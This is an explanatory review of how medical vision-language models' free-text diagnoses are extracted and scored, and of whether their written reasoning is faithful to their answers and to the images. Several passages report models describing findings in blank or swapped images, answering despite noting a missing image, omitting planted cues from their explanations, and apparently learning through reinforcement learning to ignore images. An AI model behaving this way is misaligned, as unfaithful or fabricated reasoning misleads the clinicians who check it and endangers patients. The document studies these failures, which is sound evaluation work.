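# Free-text diagnostic reasoning in medical vision-language models: its reliability, and how extracted diagnoses are scored

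## What happens between a model's written answer and its score?

A medical vision-language model (VLM) is a program that takes a medical image and some text, usually a question or an instruction, and writes text in reply. The image may be a chest X-ray, a CT or MRI scan, a photograph of skin or a slide of stained tissue. *Aloe-Vision* (Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) traces these systems from early adaptations of general-purpose models, such as Med-Flamingo and LLaVA-Med in 2023, to larger ones such as Lingshu and Hulu-Med in 2025. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) describes a more recent example, Neuro-VL, which learned from nearly one million brain-imaging studies from routine care and can discuss a complete examination in conversation or write the radiology report.

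These models produce prose, but developers mostly publish numbers about them, such as the share of cases a model got right. Extraction, the step that connects the two, is any procedure that turns the prose into a label from a fixed list or a verdict of correct or incorrect.

How much extraction an answer needs depends on its form. Naeem, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PathOPEN*, had pathologists write questions in three forms for the same tissue images: yes or no, a choice among five options, and an open question whose reference answer explains its reasoning in at least 15 to 20 words. In radiology, the answer can also be a full report, which covers everything of note in a scan rather than answering a single question. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, whatever the form of the question. This complicates extraction even for multiple choice, because a model that reasons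 through the options names several of them. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore scores both the first and the last option mentioned, and reports whichever strategy gives the higher accuracy.

Most test questions are still closed. The set of medical image benchmarks that Guasch-Martí and colleagues assembled from earlier work has about 152,000 multiple-choice or yes/no questions and about 2,000 open ones.

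### Why ask for prose at all?

Closed questions are much easier to score than open ones, but open questions are closer to clinical work because clinicians write prose. Radiologists write reports, for example, so a tool that drafts reports needs to be tested on reports. A written answer can also include the findings behind a diagnosis, the alternatives, and the degree of doubt, which a multiple-choice answer leaves out.

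The other reason is that a list of options reveals a lot about the answer. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, compare this with human exams, where recalling an answer is generally harder than recognising it. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested a range of models on 2,576 text-only medical questions with and without answer options, and accuracy was 31.3 percentage points lower without them. The two medically specialised models had the largest drops, 40.0 and 37.6 points. In *ROUNDS* (2026), average accuracy was 76.9% with options and 57.0% without, and on one set of dermatology cases it fell from 79.7% to 44.3%.

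Image questions can also show this split between multiple-choice and open-question performance. *Option-Aware Retrieval and Task-Specific VLM Adaptation for Medical VQA* (Kirscher, Koser and Pirk, 2026) describes a competition system that scored 93.2% on multiple choice, against 29.4% for an off-the-shelf baseline. On open questions, the same system scored 1.245 out of 4 for agreement with the reference answer, below the baseline's 1.588.

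Part of these drops comes from the change in format rather than from missing medical knowledge. A model that guesses among five options is right a fifth of the time, and it loses that advantage when the options are removed. A grader then also has to decide whether "heart failure" matches "acute cardiac decompensation", and every good answer it rejects makes the drop look bigger. Free-text questions test a model more thoroughly, but their scores depend more on extraction.

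If a model returns probabilities or a single token (roughly, one word) instead of prose, there is very little to extract. In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*, Erickson and Salehi (2026) tested two "System 1" decision models, which return probabilities, on seven radiology tasks. For comparison, they read a single output token from each of three generative models. They conclude that System 1 models can do important radiology tasks with high accuracy, using far less computation than language models that reason and answer in free text. Avoiding prose seems reasonable for a narrow question, but it leaves out the findings and doubts that a written answer can include, and it can't be used to test a model's written reports.

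### One X-ray, from question to score

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked openly available models 2,548 yes-or-no questions. They describe their procedure in enough detail to trace an invented case through it.

Lotfinia and colleagues gave the models a frontal chest X-ray, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and asked, "Is pleural effusion present in this chest X-ray?" A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. They also told the models to answer with a single word. Without that instruction, a model might write, "There is blunting of the left costophrenic angle, which may reflect a small effusion. No pneumothorax." Fluid tends to collect in the costophrenic angle, the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs. A doctor would take the answer as a hedged yes.

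Before a model's written answer can be scored, an extractor has to turn it into a label. There are three kinds of extractor. A parser is a program that applies fixed text patterns, such as a search for "yes" or "Answer: B". A report labeller marks each finding on a list as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned in a radiology report. A language-model judge is a second language model that evaluators use to identify the diagnosis in a text or to decide whether that diagnosis matches the reference.

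The invented answer shows how far these can diverge. The main parser of Lotfinia and colleagues checks the first word and then looks for a plain yes or no in the first 60 characters. It finds neither here, so the result is an unparsed output, a response without a label. They also tried a more permissive parser, which accepts the first free-standing yes or no anywhere in the text. That one returns No, which it takes from "No pneumothorax". A report labeller might well return "uncertain", and a judge would probably return yes. (With the single-word instruction in place this trouble mostly goes away. Every answer from the models that do not reason at length was then the first word of the output.)

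The extracted diagnosis is then compared with the reference label, the answer that counts as correct. The X-rays in this example come from MIMIC-CXR, a large hospital collection in which each study has a radiologist's report. The radiologist wrote the report for the patient's doctors and did not assign benchmark labels. Instead, an automatic labeller converted the reports into labels for 14 categories. If a report reads "Small left pleural effusion, unchanged," the labeller gives "effusion: present".

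Extraction has therefore happened twice, once on the model's text and once on the radiologist's. The second is easy to forget because it happened when the dataset was built, often years before the model existed. It also makes large datasets practical. *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes hand labelling as slow and laborious, and reports that automatic labelling until recently required a custom-trained language model for each use. General language models can now do it from a prompt. Some reference answers are not extracted at all. For *PathOPEN*, pathologists wrote them directly.

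When the model's output is itself a report, a labeller or similar classifier can be used on it too. In *Decompose and Describe*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) had five models write reports on chest CT scans, then used a trained text classifier to label each report for 18 categories of disease.

The last step adds up the cases, which requires deciding how to treat responses that have no label. Lotfinia and colleagues leave them out and report them separately, while Naeem and colleagues count an unparseable multiple-choice answer as wrong. As a control, Lotfinia and colleagues also tested a language model on the questions without any images. On 251 questions it declined to answer and asked for the image, which was about the best response available to it. Its accuracy is 55.3% if non-answers are left out and 49.8% if they are counted as wrong.

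Unparsed outputs can also cap a score. In a trial on 20 multiple-choice questions, Naeem and colleagues could parse only 17 responses from Patho-R1, a pathology model that reasons before it answers, however long they let its responses run. Under their rule, it could have scored at most 85% on those questions. Using a language model as a backup parser does not always solve this. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) uses text patterns first and a language model where the patterns fail, but still could not extract an answer from 7.91% of one large model's runs.

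### Four errors that look the same

Suppose the effusion case ends up in the "wrong" column. At least four different things could have put it there.

The model may have misread the image, which certainly happens. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0% on a balanced set of 200 X-rays, while the automated systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

The model's wording may also misstate its answer. *PSF-Med* (2026), which tests models on reworded chest X-ray questions, gives the example "Yes, there is no pneumothorax", in which the first word contradicts the rest. The evaluators excluded such responses instead of guessing. A model can even give different answers about the same image depending on the form of the request. *MedGEN-Bench* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows a CT image for which a model picked a valid answer from a list of options and then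 wrote a report that the image did not support.

The extractor may have extracted the wrong answer from clear prose, as the permissive parser did in the invented example above. When Lotfinia and colleagues removed the instruction to answer in a single word, LLaVA-Med-7B returned mostly empty outputs, and the few "No" answers that the parser found came from sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number".

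Finally, the reference label may be wrong, or correct for a slightly different question. The same benchmark uses the label "fracture" to score a question about rib fractures, so a model that correctly reports no broken rib in a patient with a broken collarbone would lose the point. Too few reports ruled out pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), so all 50 "absent" cases are ones the labeller had marked as uncertain.

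A correct score can also hide errors. If the labeller had missed the effusion in the radiologist's report, and the permissive parser had taken its No from "No pneumothorax", the two mistakes would have matched and the case would have counted as correct. Telling these errors apart requires a person to read the model's text, which exposes a bad extraction, and someone qualified to re-examine the image, which can expose a bad label.

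### The metrics

Evaluators summarise many cases with a few standard measures, all calculated from a table of counts. The invented counts below describe 200 X-rays, 40 of which have an effusion according to the reference label.

| | Reference: present | Reference: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted answer: yes | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Extracted answer: no | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

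- Accuracy is the share of all cases in which the answer matches the reference: (30 + 140) / 200 = 85%.
- Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that get a yes: 30 / 40 = 75%. Machine-learning papers usually call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of negative cases that get a no: 140 / 160 = 87.5%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of yes answers that are right: 30 / 50 = 60%.
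- F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, which works out as 2 × 30 / (2 × 30 + 20 + 10) = 67%. It ignores the 140 correct negatives. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over several findings.
- Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity: 81.25%.
- Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance from the row and column totals, then $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$. Here $p_e = 0.25 \times 0.20 + 0.75 \times 0.80 = 0.65$, so $\kappa = (0.85 - 0.65)/0.35 = 0.57$. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

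Accuracy is the easiest of these measures to inflate. A program that answers no to all 200 cases scores 80%, but its balanced accuracy is 50% and its kappa is 0. Similarly, in the main test of Lotfinia and colleagues, LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question it answered. Its accuracy on the questions about whether a finding was present was 59.7%, because yes was the correct answer to about 60% of them, but its balanced accuracy was 50.0%.

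PPV has a different weakness because it depends on how common the finding is. If sensitivity stays at 75% and specificity at 87.5%, but only 5% of patients have an effusion instead of 20%, PPV falls from 60% to 24%. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2021) list failure to correct for prevalence as a pitfall in *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics*.

It usually helps to look at more than one of these numbers. Wang and colleagues asked their models a yes/no question about each disease, then asked for a full report on the same scans. For HuluMed-7B, macro-F1 was 46.3% on the questions and 21.3% on the reports. Recall fell from 87.2% on the questions to 15.4% on the reports, while precision rose from 33.4% to 52.5%. The model answered yes far too often when questioned directly and mentioned very little in its reports. Some of the gap might also come from the text classifier, which is used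 to score the reports but not the yes/no answers. If it misses findings that a report mentions, recall on the reports will look worse than it is.

The same measures can describe an extractor. The columns of the table then hold a competent human reader's interpretation of each text, and the rows hold what the extractor returned. Sensitivity is then the share of truly positive texts that the extractor marks as positive. Human readers are also an imperfect reference here. Philipp and colleagues had ten physicians judge whether written answers to clinical questions were correct, and the average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.612.

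The reader study by Lotfinia and colleagues also uses kappa. It reports that the two radiologists who read the balanced set scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and elsewhere that they agreed with the benchmark's labels with a kappa of 0.720 and 0.640. These are the same results in two forms. Half of the 200 cases are positive, so chance agreement is 50%, and (0.86 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.72. Reporting the result as accuracy treats the higher-scoring radiologist's 28 disagreements with the labels as the radiologist's mistakes, whereas using it to check the labels treats them as possible mistakes in the labels. Neither figure shows whether the radiologist or the label is right, and the same problem arises whenever a model disagrees with those labels.

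## Does the written reasoning match the model's diagnosis and the image?

Even a perfect extractor can only recover the diagnosis that a model wrote down. It cannot show whether the text accurately records how the model reached that diagnosis. Researchers usually discuss this question as "faithfulness", a term that covers at least three properties that need different tests.

Suppose a model is given the X-ray from the earlier example, writes "The left costophrenic angle is blunted, which suggests a small effusion," and then answers yes. The reasoning supports the answer, and anyone who knows some medicine can check this from the text alone.

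It is harder to tell whether the reasoning influenced the answer, because the model might have given the same answer whatever it had written beforehand. To find out, researchers have to change the reasoning or the input and see whether the answer changes.

The reasoning also may not be based on the image. Textbooks mention blunted angles when they discuss effusions, so a model could mention them without using the X-ray. Researchers test for this by swapping, covering or removing the image while keeping the question the same, or by asking radiologists to compare the text with the image.

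A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, if a model answers yes to every question about effusion and always describes a blunted costophrenic angle, its reasoning matches its answers, but neither depends on the patient's image.

### Findings that contradict the conclusion

Disagreement between a model's reasoning and its answer is the most direct problem for scoring, because the extractor then has two diagnoses to choose from. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, found it when they tested five commercial models on 50 difficult scans in August 2025. GPT-5 scored highest of the models, at 30%, while board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and trainees 45%. Datta and colleagues then classified the errors in the models' reasoning, with help from radiologists and cognitive psychologists, and illustrated each type with a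 case from GPT-5.

| Type of error | What GPT-5 did |
|---|---|
| Under-detection | Missed a ureterocele, a balloon-like swelling where the ureter enters the bladder |
| Over-detection | Reported multiple cysts in kidneys that looked normal |
| Mislocalisation | Found a cyst in the chest but did not place it in the right atrium of the heart |
| Misinterpretation | Noticed a raised collarbone, then diagnosed a dislocation of the wrong joint |
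| Premature closure | Settled on one brain disease because of a single affected region |
| Findings-summary discordance | Described overinflated lungs, then called the X-ray normal |

The first three rows are failures to describe the image correctly, and the last is a failure of agreement. In that last case, an extractor that read the findings would record an abnormality, while one that read the conclusion would record a normal X-ray. The table doesn't cover influence, which a reader can't see in the text. Datta and colleagues give no rates, so their taxonomy doesn't show how often these failures occur.

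The prompt's instructions can also cause a mismatch. One of the 50 patients had two tarsal coalitions, which are abnormal connections between bones of the foot. GPT-5 identified both in its reasoning but gave only one in the diagnosis that the graders scored, probably because the prompt asked for a single diagnosis.

Evaluations that score only final answers miss this kind of problem. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* examines general-purpose models further trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Misleading captions and incorrect reasoning in the prompt made the open-source models do substantially worse, and the drop was larger when the scores also accounted for whether the reasoning matched the answer.

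### Does the reasoning influence the answer?

Medical vision-language models write from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the answer can't have caused it. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) told their models to start with "Yes" or "No" and then explain briefly. This makes the answer easy to extract, but it also means every explanation justifies an answer the model has already given.

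If the reasoning comes first, researchers have to intervene, for example by planting a cue in the input and checking whether the explanation mentions it. If the cue changes the answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out a cause of the answer. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) ran this test on six VLMs with questions about chest X-rays in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*. The cue could be a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the image.

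Moll and colleagues scored the explanations for attribution (roughly, whether they acknowledge what influenced the answer), clinical fidelity, and whether their tone of confidence was appropriate. Proprietary models scored 25.0% on attribution and open-source models 1.4%. The gap in fidelity was much smaller, 36.1% against 31.7%. Text cues shifted the explanations more than visual cues did. Some open-source models matched the proprietary ones in accuracy, so accurate answers don't imply good explanations. Even an explanation that acknowledged a cue was not necessarily grounded in the image.

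Scores like these depend on who judges the explanations, so four radiologists also rated them. Moll and colleagues used Kendall's tau-b to compare the radiologists' ratings with the original scores. This rank correlation is 1 when two raters put the cases in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. It was 0.670 for attribution, 0.387 for fidelity and 0.091 for confidence. All three values fell within the range of agreement among the radiologists. For confidence this is not very reassuring, because it means some radiologists agreed with each other about as poorly.

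Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, intervene on the reasoning itself. Their experiment, from July 2026, used two small open models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B, and questions that clinicians had written about radiology images. The main results concern closed questions, mostly yes or no. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model receives an image and a question, and writes its reasoning and an answer.
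2. A separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, changes exactly one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as the side, size or presence of a finding. It also states which answer the edited reasoning implies.
3. The researchers keep the cases in which the implied answer differs from the model's own.
4. The model answers again with the edited reasoning in front of it, and the researchers count how often it switches to the implied answer.

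How often the models changed their answers depended on how the edited text was given to them. When Bhowal and Mahanta presented it as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med changed its answer in 33.3% of cases and MedGemma in 55.9%. When they put it in place of the model's own reasoning and had the model continue from it, the rates were 73.5% and 61.6%. Rewording the reasoning without changing its clinical content altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were mostly reacting to the clinical content rather than the wording.

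The label on the text also mattered. LLaVA-Med adopted the implied answer in only 16.0% of cases when the prompt described the same edited text as "your own earlier finding". Telling a model that it wrote the text evidently has a very different effect from placing the text in the model's own response.

Bhowal and Mahanta conclude that both models use their stated reasoning in most of the cases tested. The evidence is decent but narrower than that conclusion suggests. More than half of the edits for LLaVA-Med (285 of 479) changed whether something was present or absent. Reasoning that includes "there is no effusion" more or less answers the question "Is there an effusion?", so a model that then answers no is only being consistent. The models also followed these edits most often, at 86.0% for LLaVA-Med and 74.3% for MedGemma. They followed edits that swapped left and right in just 17.2% and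 47.4% of cases, respectively, although there were only 29 and 38 such cases. These low rates are worrying in medicine, where a mistake about the side can lead to an operation on the wrong part of the body.

A model can also respond to a planted error without having needed its original reasoning. Bhowal and Mahanta compared answers given from the image alone with answers given when the model also had its own unedited reasoning as evidence. The two differed in only 10.5% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 18.0% for MedGemma. So the reasoning could push the answer around, but the models usually reached the same answer without it. (LLaVA-Med's "reasoning" was also very short, at 10.7 words on average.)

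Placing text in the model's own reasoning requires open weights, which rules out most commercial systems. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* describes tests that don't need access to the weights, including one that ablates the stated reasoning. It applies them to three closed models, but only on text questions.

Some indirect evidence about commercial models that read images comes from *DrVD-Bench* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which asked a series of questions about the same image, from the type of scan to the diagnosis. In tests from May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed 48% of images correctly when it answered each question separately, but 35% when its earlier answers stayed in the conversation. Grok-3 fell from 33% to 18%, while GPT-4o stayed at 40%. The earlier answers apparently made Gemini's and Grok's diagnoses less accurate.

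### Does the answer depend on the image?

If a model would give the same answer whatever the image, its description of the image can't explain that answer. To test whether answers depend on the image, Lotfinia and colleagues kept the question fixed and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. They tested eight systems: five VLMs, two language models that received only the question, and a simple image classifier, RAD-DINO.

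In a same-label swap, both patients have the finding in question or both lack it, so an ideal system would change 0% of its correct answers (first column below). In an opposite-label swap, only one of them has it, so an ideal system would change 100% of its correct answers (second column).

| System | Correct answers changed, same-label swap | Correct answers changed, opposite-label swap |
|---|---|---|
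| RAD-DINO (image only) | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The top four systems clearly use the image, since their answers change much more often when the label changes. They still keep about half of their correct answers when the label is reversed, but in some of these cases they may have used the new X-ray and misread it. The gap between the two columns equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the replacement X-rays, so Gemma-4-26B's gap of about 31 points corresponds to a balanced accuracy of roughly 65%. That is consistent with a model that uses the image but interprets it with mediocre accuracy. Errors in the automatic labels would also shrink the gap.

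Mistral-Small-4-119B changes its answer when the image changes, but about as often when the finding stays the same as when it differs. LLaVA-Med-7B, which always answers yes, never changed a correct answer.

That pattern also explains its score of 47.9% on the full set of 2,548 questions. The correct answer is "yes" for 1,222 of them (48.0%), and the small difference comes from 35 questions that got no usable answer.

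The 55.3% of the text-only control, MedGemma-27B-text, has a similar explanation. This model said yes to 92.6% of the questions about whether a finding was present. The full set combines three sources:

- In 452 questions the finding is always present. The model got 415 right, or 91.8%.
- Another 1,400 questions have a nearly even mix of answers. It got 650 right, or 46.4%, which is slightly worse than answering no every time.
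- The remaining 696 ask whether a sentence from a report fits the X-ray. Apart from the 251 that it declined to answer, it got about 205 of 445 right.

The text-only model answered 1,270 of 2,297 questions correctly in total. Two VLMs that received the X-rays, LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral-Small-4-119B, scored lower. An advantage from seeing the image appeared only on the questions that require it, where Gemma-4-26B beat the text-only model by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy.

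A swap changes the whole image, so it doesn't show which part the model relied on. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also blacked out the finding in the 452 X-rays on which radiologists had marked it. Gemma-4-26B changed 29.8% of its correct answers when the marked region was covered, compared with 9.6% when a patch of the same size covered a similar region elsewhere. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 17.5% and 13.5%, so covering the finding made little more difference than covering another region. The models were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the marked region.

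All of these answers were single words. *Beyond Accuracy*, by Zafar, Murali and Vashist, also examines the written reasoning. It substitutes blank or shuffled images and counts how often a model makes claims about what it sees even though its answer is the same for every image. Cohere Labs' summary of this work, *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, reports that reinforcement learning raised benchmark accuracy but made the models depend less on the image. Training that rewards only correct answers would plausibly do this, since it also rewards correct guesses based on the question alone.

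Larger commercial models have the problem too. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (October 2026), Felizzi, Causio and colleagues gave an unnamed frontier model 60 medical exam questions with a blank picture in place of the image. The model pointed out the blank picture in 35 cases but answered 29 of those anyway.

Zhou and colleagues asked about the lesion and the diagnosis separately. A doctor would normally have to find the lesion before making a diagnosis. Yet 12 of the 19 models they tested scored higher on diagnosis than on lesions, a pattern the researchers call "overdiagnosis without understanding". OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 48% on diagnosis and 41% on lesions.

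The comparison is weaker than the name suggests. Seven models showed the reverse, and the two sets of questions used different images and may not have been equally hard. Where the benchmark asks about lesions and diagnoses on the same image, all five models with published results did better on lesions. Zhou and colleagues got a more convincing result with CT scans from which they had digitally erased the lesion. On questions that tested whether a model noticed that the lesion was missing, o3 scored 19% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16%, both worse than guessing, although they scored 52% and 71% on CT diagnosis. Both models date from spring 2025, and newer ones may do better.

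### Information that never reaches the answer

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has registered the finding. Kale and Bajwa's November 2026 audit of five small open models includes 432 chest X-rays with a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse). MedGemma-4B detected 38% of them and Lingshu-7B detected 67%. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered no to all 432, with fluent, specific explanations. HuatuoGPT-Vision often wrote that the lung fields were "well-expanded", and Qwen2.5-VL described the sign to look for and then said it was absent.

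Qwen2.5-VL-7B was far from answering correctly on the positive X-rays, giving "yes" an average probability of just 2.6%. A version of the model with ten times as many parameters found only 4% of the cases, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

Kale and Bajwa trained linear probes to look for the finding inside the models. A linear probe is a simple classifier, used here to predict whether the pneumothorax is present from the numbers a model computes internally just before it answers. They scored the probes by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a probe ranks a random positive X-ray above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

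On the original X-rays, the probe reached only 0.545 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.613 for HuatuoGPT-Vision. Kale and Bajwa then used a second dataset, SIIM-ACR, in which radiologists had outlined every pneumothorax. Both models again detected none of 432 cases, but the probes reached 0.716 and 0.746. The probe for Lingshu, which detected most of the cases, reached 0.851.

Kale and Bajwa interpret this to mean that the models represent the pneumothorax internally but suppress it in their output. As they acknowledge, the probe shows only that the information is available, not that the models use it. The probe may also have detected chest drains instead of the pneumothorax, since many of these patients already have a drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. When Kale and Bajwa kept only the 92 positive X-rays without a visible drain, the AUC for the two failing models dropped to 0.421 and 0.411, below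 chance. They regard SIIM-ACR as the decisive test because its outlines confirm the diagnosis. But a patient with a confirmed pneumothorax can also have a drain, so the outlines don't fully remove this doubt.

The text does not contain whatever the probes detected, so even a perfect extractor would return "no pneumothorax" every time.

A model's description of an image might still contain more information than its direct answer. McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* by asking four small open models to describe images in detail. GPT-5.1 then decided from each description alone whether the disease was present. The four diseases were brain tumours, pneumonia, skin cancer and a form of breast cancer, with 100 images for each.

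The gains over direct answers were uneven. Gemma's F1 rose by about 10 points on pneumonia and 23 points on skin cancer, to 65% on both. MedGemma's F1 on brain tumours rose only from 83% to 84%, and all the models stayed near chance on breast cancer.

Even the larger gains are less impressive than they look, because half of the images were positive, and answering yes for every image in such a set gives an F1 of 67%. Refusals probably also account for part of the improvement, since they counted as wrong in the direct test and never occurred when GPT-5.1 gave the answer. McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the descriptions recover only a limited amount.

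Their design does expose a problem for evaluations that use a strong language model as the extractor. Unless its instructions limit it to diagnoses stated in the text, the extractor can make a diagnosis itself. If a VLM describes only a hazy patch in the lower lung and GPT-5.1 concludes that this is pneumonia, the VLM gets credit for GPT-5.1's diagnosis.

The form of the question can also change the result, even for recent commercial systems. In October 2026, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5, on 32 deliberately difficult patient cases, most of them orthopaedic. A surgeon graded all 224 responses, and a panel of nineteen physicians reviewed the grades. Only 47 responses passed.

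Six of the scenarios appeared twice, once as multiple choice and once as an open question, with the same patient and images, giving 42 pairs of verdicts. In 16 pairs (38%), the system passed one form and failed the other. It passed only the open question in ten of these and only the multiple-choice question in six.

The grading notes suggest why a system can pass in one format and fail in the other. In free text, it can pass by describing every reasonable option, while in multiple choice it has to choose one. But a list of options can also point a system to something it would have missed. For one patient with two fractures, four systems passed the multiple-choice version and only two gave an acceptable free-text answer.

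Some of the 16 changes probably have other causes. One scenario, about the neck, accounts for six of the ten cases in which only the open answer passed. Each system answered each question once, and Sharma and colleagues report that the same system sometimes gave a different answer on another day. The pass criteria also differed, since an open answer passed if it would lead to acceptable care, while a multiple-choice answer needed both the right option and sound reasoning. The 38% is therefore better evidence that format matters than of how much it matters.

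### Reasoning can be useful without being the cause

Readers don't necessarily need to know what produced a diagnosis to judge whether it is right. When GPT-5 reported cysts in normal kidneys, a radiologist could look at the kidneys and see none. That check works equally well whether or not the sentence about cysts led to the diagnosis.

In one ClinEdge case, which paired a patient's images with a misleading history, all seven systems chose the correct option. The physicians also read the reasoning and failed three of the systems for misinterpreting the image. Scoring only the chosen options would have missed these errors.

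Bhowal and Mahanta's results also give this view some support. Both models followed edited reasoning more often than not when it appeared in their own text, so an error in the reasoning may well have affected the answer.

This kind of checking requires someone who has the image and can interpret it. The tone of the text is little help, since no system in ClinEdge expressed uncertainty on any case it failed. Asking the model whether it is sure doesn't help much either. When Felizzi and colleagues asked, their model changed 62.5% of its answers with the real image and 51.8% with the blank one. None of these experiments measured whether clinicians catch more errors with a written explanation than without one, and a persuasive but false explanation could conceivably make them catch fewer.

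Most automatic extractors receive only the text, so unlike a clinician, they cannot check it against the image. They can detect a contradiction within the text, such as a description of overinflated lungs followed by a diagnosis of a normal X-ray. But if the text describes fully expanded lungs and no pneumothorax, they cannot determine whether a lung has in fact collapsed.

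## Why is a written diagnosis hard to turn into a label?

A label set usually has two or three values for each finding, such as present, absent and uncertain. Doctors don't write reports to fit these values, and models trained on those reports don't generate text to fit them either. Most research on this problem concerns radiologists' reports, but the same difficulties arise with model-generated text.

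### Negation, hedging and changes of mind

Radiologists use much of a report to rule things out, so a disease's name in the text is weak evidence that the patient has it. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) studied 1,473 chest X-ray reports in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, and 854 of the 897 definite statements about pneumothorax (95%) were negative. One "no" can also cover several findings, as in "no consolidation, effusion or pneumothorax", so an extractor has to work out which findings it negates.

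Some phrases only look like negations. A rule that treats "exclude" as a negation will turn "cannot exclude pneumothorax" into "no pneumothorax". Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, therefore made their report labeller check for "cannot exclude" first and return "uncertain". Even "no fracture identified" is less firm than "no fracture", and the essay *Radiology reporting* lists it among the phrases that make a report less certain.

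Even a system designed to preserve negation can get it wrong. *NSIDDx* (Singh, 2026) describes a diagnostic program for written case histories that codes a symptom as +1 if the patient has it, −1 if the patient denies it and 0 if it is unrecorded. A language model sorts the symptoms into present and denied. The program then matches each symptom to a term in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of symptoms and signs, by comparing their wording or their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning).

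In tests on 750 published case reports, Singh found 26 cases in which a denied symptom became positive evidence. A denial of pain became "pain insensitivity", a denial of hemoptysis (coughing up blood) became hemoptysis, and "no remarkable family history" became hereditary fructose intolerance. Singh doesn't report how many denials the program handled, so the error rate is unknown. The program coded denials explicitly, which Singh argues is necessary for detecting such errors, but the errors still occurred when it matched symptoms to terms.

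Hedging is also common. About 15% of the findings in the reports that Rabaey and colleagues studied were tentative. They list 42 phrases that express doubt, and the most frequent is "or". An extractor can easily misread this word, because "pneumonia or edema" means that either diagnosis is uncertain, while "no effusion or pneumothorax" rules out both.

Rabaey and colleagues had four language models rank hedging phrases by strength, and two radiologists then assigned probabilities to the ends of the scale. The resulting probabilities were 17% for "less likely" and 84% for "most likely". A labeller that marks both as "uncertain" loses this difference.

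A hedged answer can be as good as a confident one. *CheXthought* (2026) compares people's written explanations of chest X-rays with the original reports. The reader hedged but agreed with the report in 22.7% of the explanations, and was confident but disagreed in 23.0%.

An answer may also list several candidate diagnoses, such as "pneumonia, edema or hemorrhage", and can reasonably be scored as correct if any of them is right or only if the first one is. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, asked language models for lists of possible diagnoses in 61 published hospital cases. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis 75.5% of the time but put it first only 43.9% of the time.

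Finally, a writer can retract a diagnosis. A model that reasons before it answers might write, "The opacity at the left base looks like pneumonia. On the lateral view it is a fat pad, so there is no pneumonia." The CheXpert labeller would return pneumonia, because it marks a finding as present if any mention of it is positive. That rule is reasonable for the summary of a finished report, where retractions should be rare, but it works poorly on a model's reasoning. Using the last mention instead would fix this example but fail on "No pneumonia. If the fever persists, suspect early pneumonia."

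### When are two diagnoses the same?

Clinicians have many ways to write the same thing. "SOB", "shortness of breath" and "dyspnea" all name one symptom, and *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) treats "worrisome for" and "concerning for" as equivalent hedges. Model answers vary too. In *H-DDx*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 22 language models for five possible diagnoses in each of 730 synthetic patient cases and got 4,905 different strings.

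Sometimes a text describes a condition without naming it. For example, a visible pleural line with a collapsed lung means pneumothorax. In *Ran Score*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that their language-model extractor often missed such descriptions until they added examples to its prompt.

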